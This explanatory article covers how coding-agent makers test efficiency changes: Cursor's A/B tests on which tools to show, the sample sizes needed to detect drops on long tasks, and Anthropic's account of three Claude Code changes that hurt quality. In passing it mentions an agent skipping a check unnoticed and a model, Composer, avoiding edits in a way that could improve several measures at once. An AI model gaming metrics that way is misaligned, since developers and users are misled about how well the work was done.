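Cursor ran A/B tests on its users to decide which tools the model did not need to see from the start. It compared several configurations on tokens, cost, latency, tool-call errors and how much people used the agent. The first three measure efficiency. Errors and usage give some indication of quality, and errors are worth tracking when the model can no longer see every tool. But neither would reveal that an agent had skipped a check if it called its tools correctly, and usage could rise because people were asking the agent to fix its own mistakes.

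Yee prefers A/B tests to benchmarks for this purpose because benchmarks often consist of hard problems and do not reflect what most people ask for. But A/B tests can miss damage to hard tasks when those tasks are a small share of requests. Suppose 5% of requests are long jobs, and a change lowers their success rate from 60% to 50%. The overall success rate falls by only half a percentage point. If the overall rate is about 80%, Cursor would need roughly 100,000 requests per version to detect that drop reliably by the usual statistical standards. If it measured long jobs separately, it would need about 400 of them per version.

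Cursor looked at its results in this way when it removed a tool that searches code by meaning. Jain reports that the comparison showed where the tool mattered most, such as in questions about large codebases. He adds that Cursor looks for consistent movement across several measures rather than relying on one. This is a sound precaution, although avoiding edits, as Composer did, could improve several measures at once.

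### A brevity instruction that passed its tests

A change meant to make a coding agent more efficient can pass the developer's tests and still do harm, as happened with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three separate changes, all meant to make the product faster or less wordy.

In the first, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium because some runs took so long that the program seemed frozen. Its internal tests had shown that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced waiting on most tasks. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss. They found Claude Code noticeably less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

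The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's allowances faster, because the servers could no longer reuse earlier work. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would not have triggered the bug.

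The third was a system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran more kinds of evaluation than before. On one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse with the word limits in place, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

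Anthropic does not explain how the limit hurt performance. Perhaps the model uses the text between calls to work out what to do next. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because it appeared in only one evaluation and Anthropic gives no sample size. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and it plans to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence.

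Because this was a line in a prompt rather than a reward, Anthropic could measure its effect by running the same model with and without it, and could undo it by deleting the line. To test a length penalty in the same way, a developer has to train the model twice, as Cognition did for SWE-1.6. Removing a habit the model has already learned takes further training or a return to an earlier version. User feedback can prompt such retraining, as when SWE-check's testers complained of false alarms.

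Anthropic also says it used training, prompts and product changes to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It doesn't say whether the training included a length penalty.
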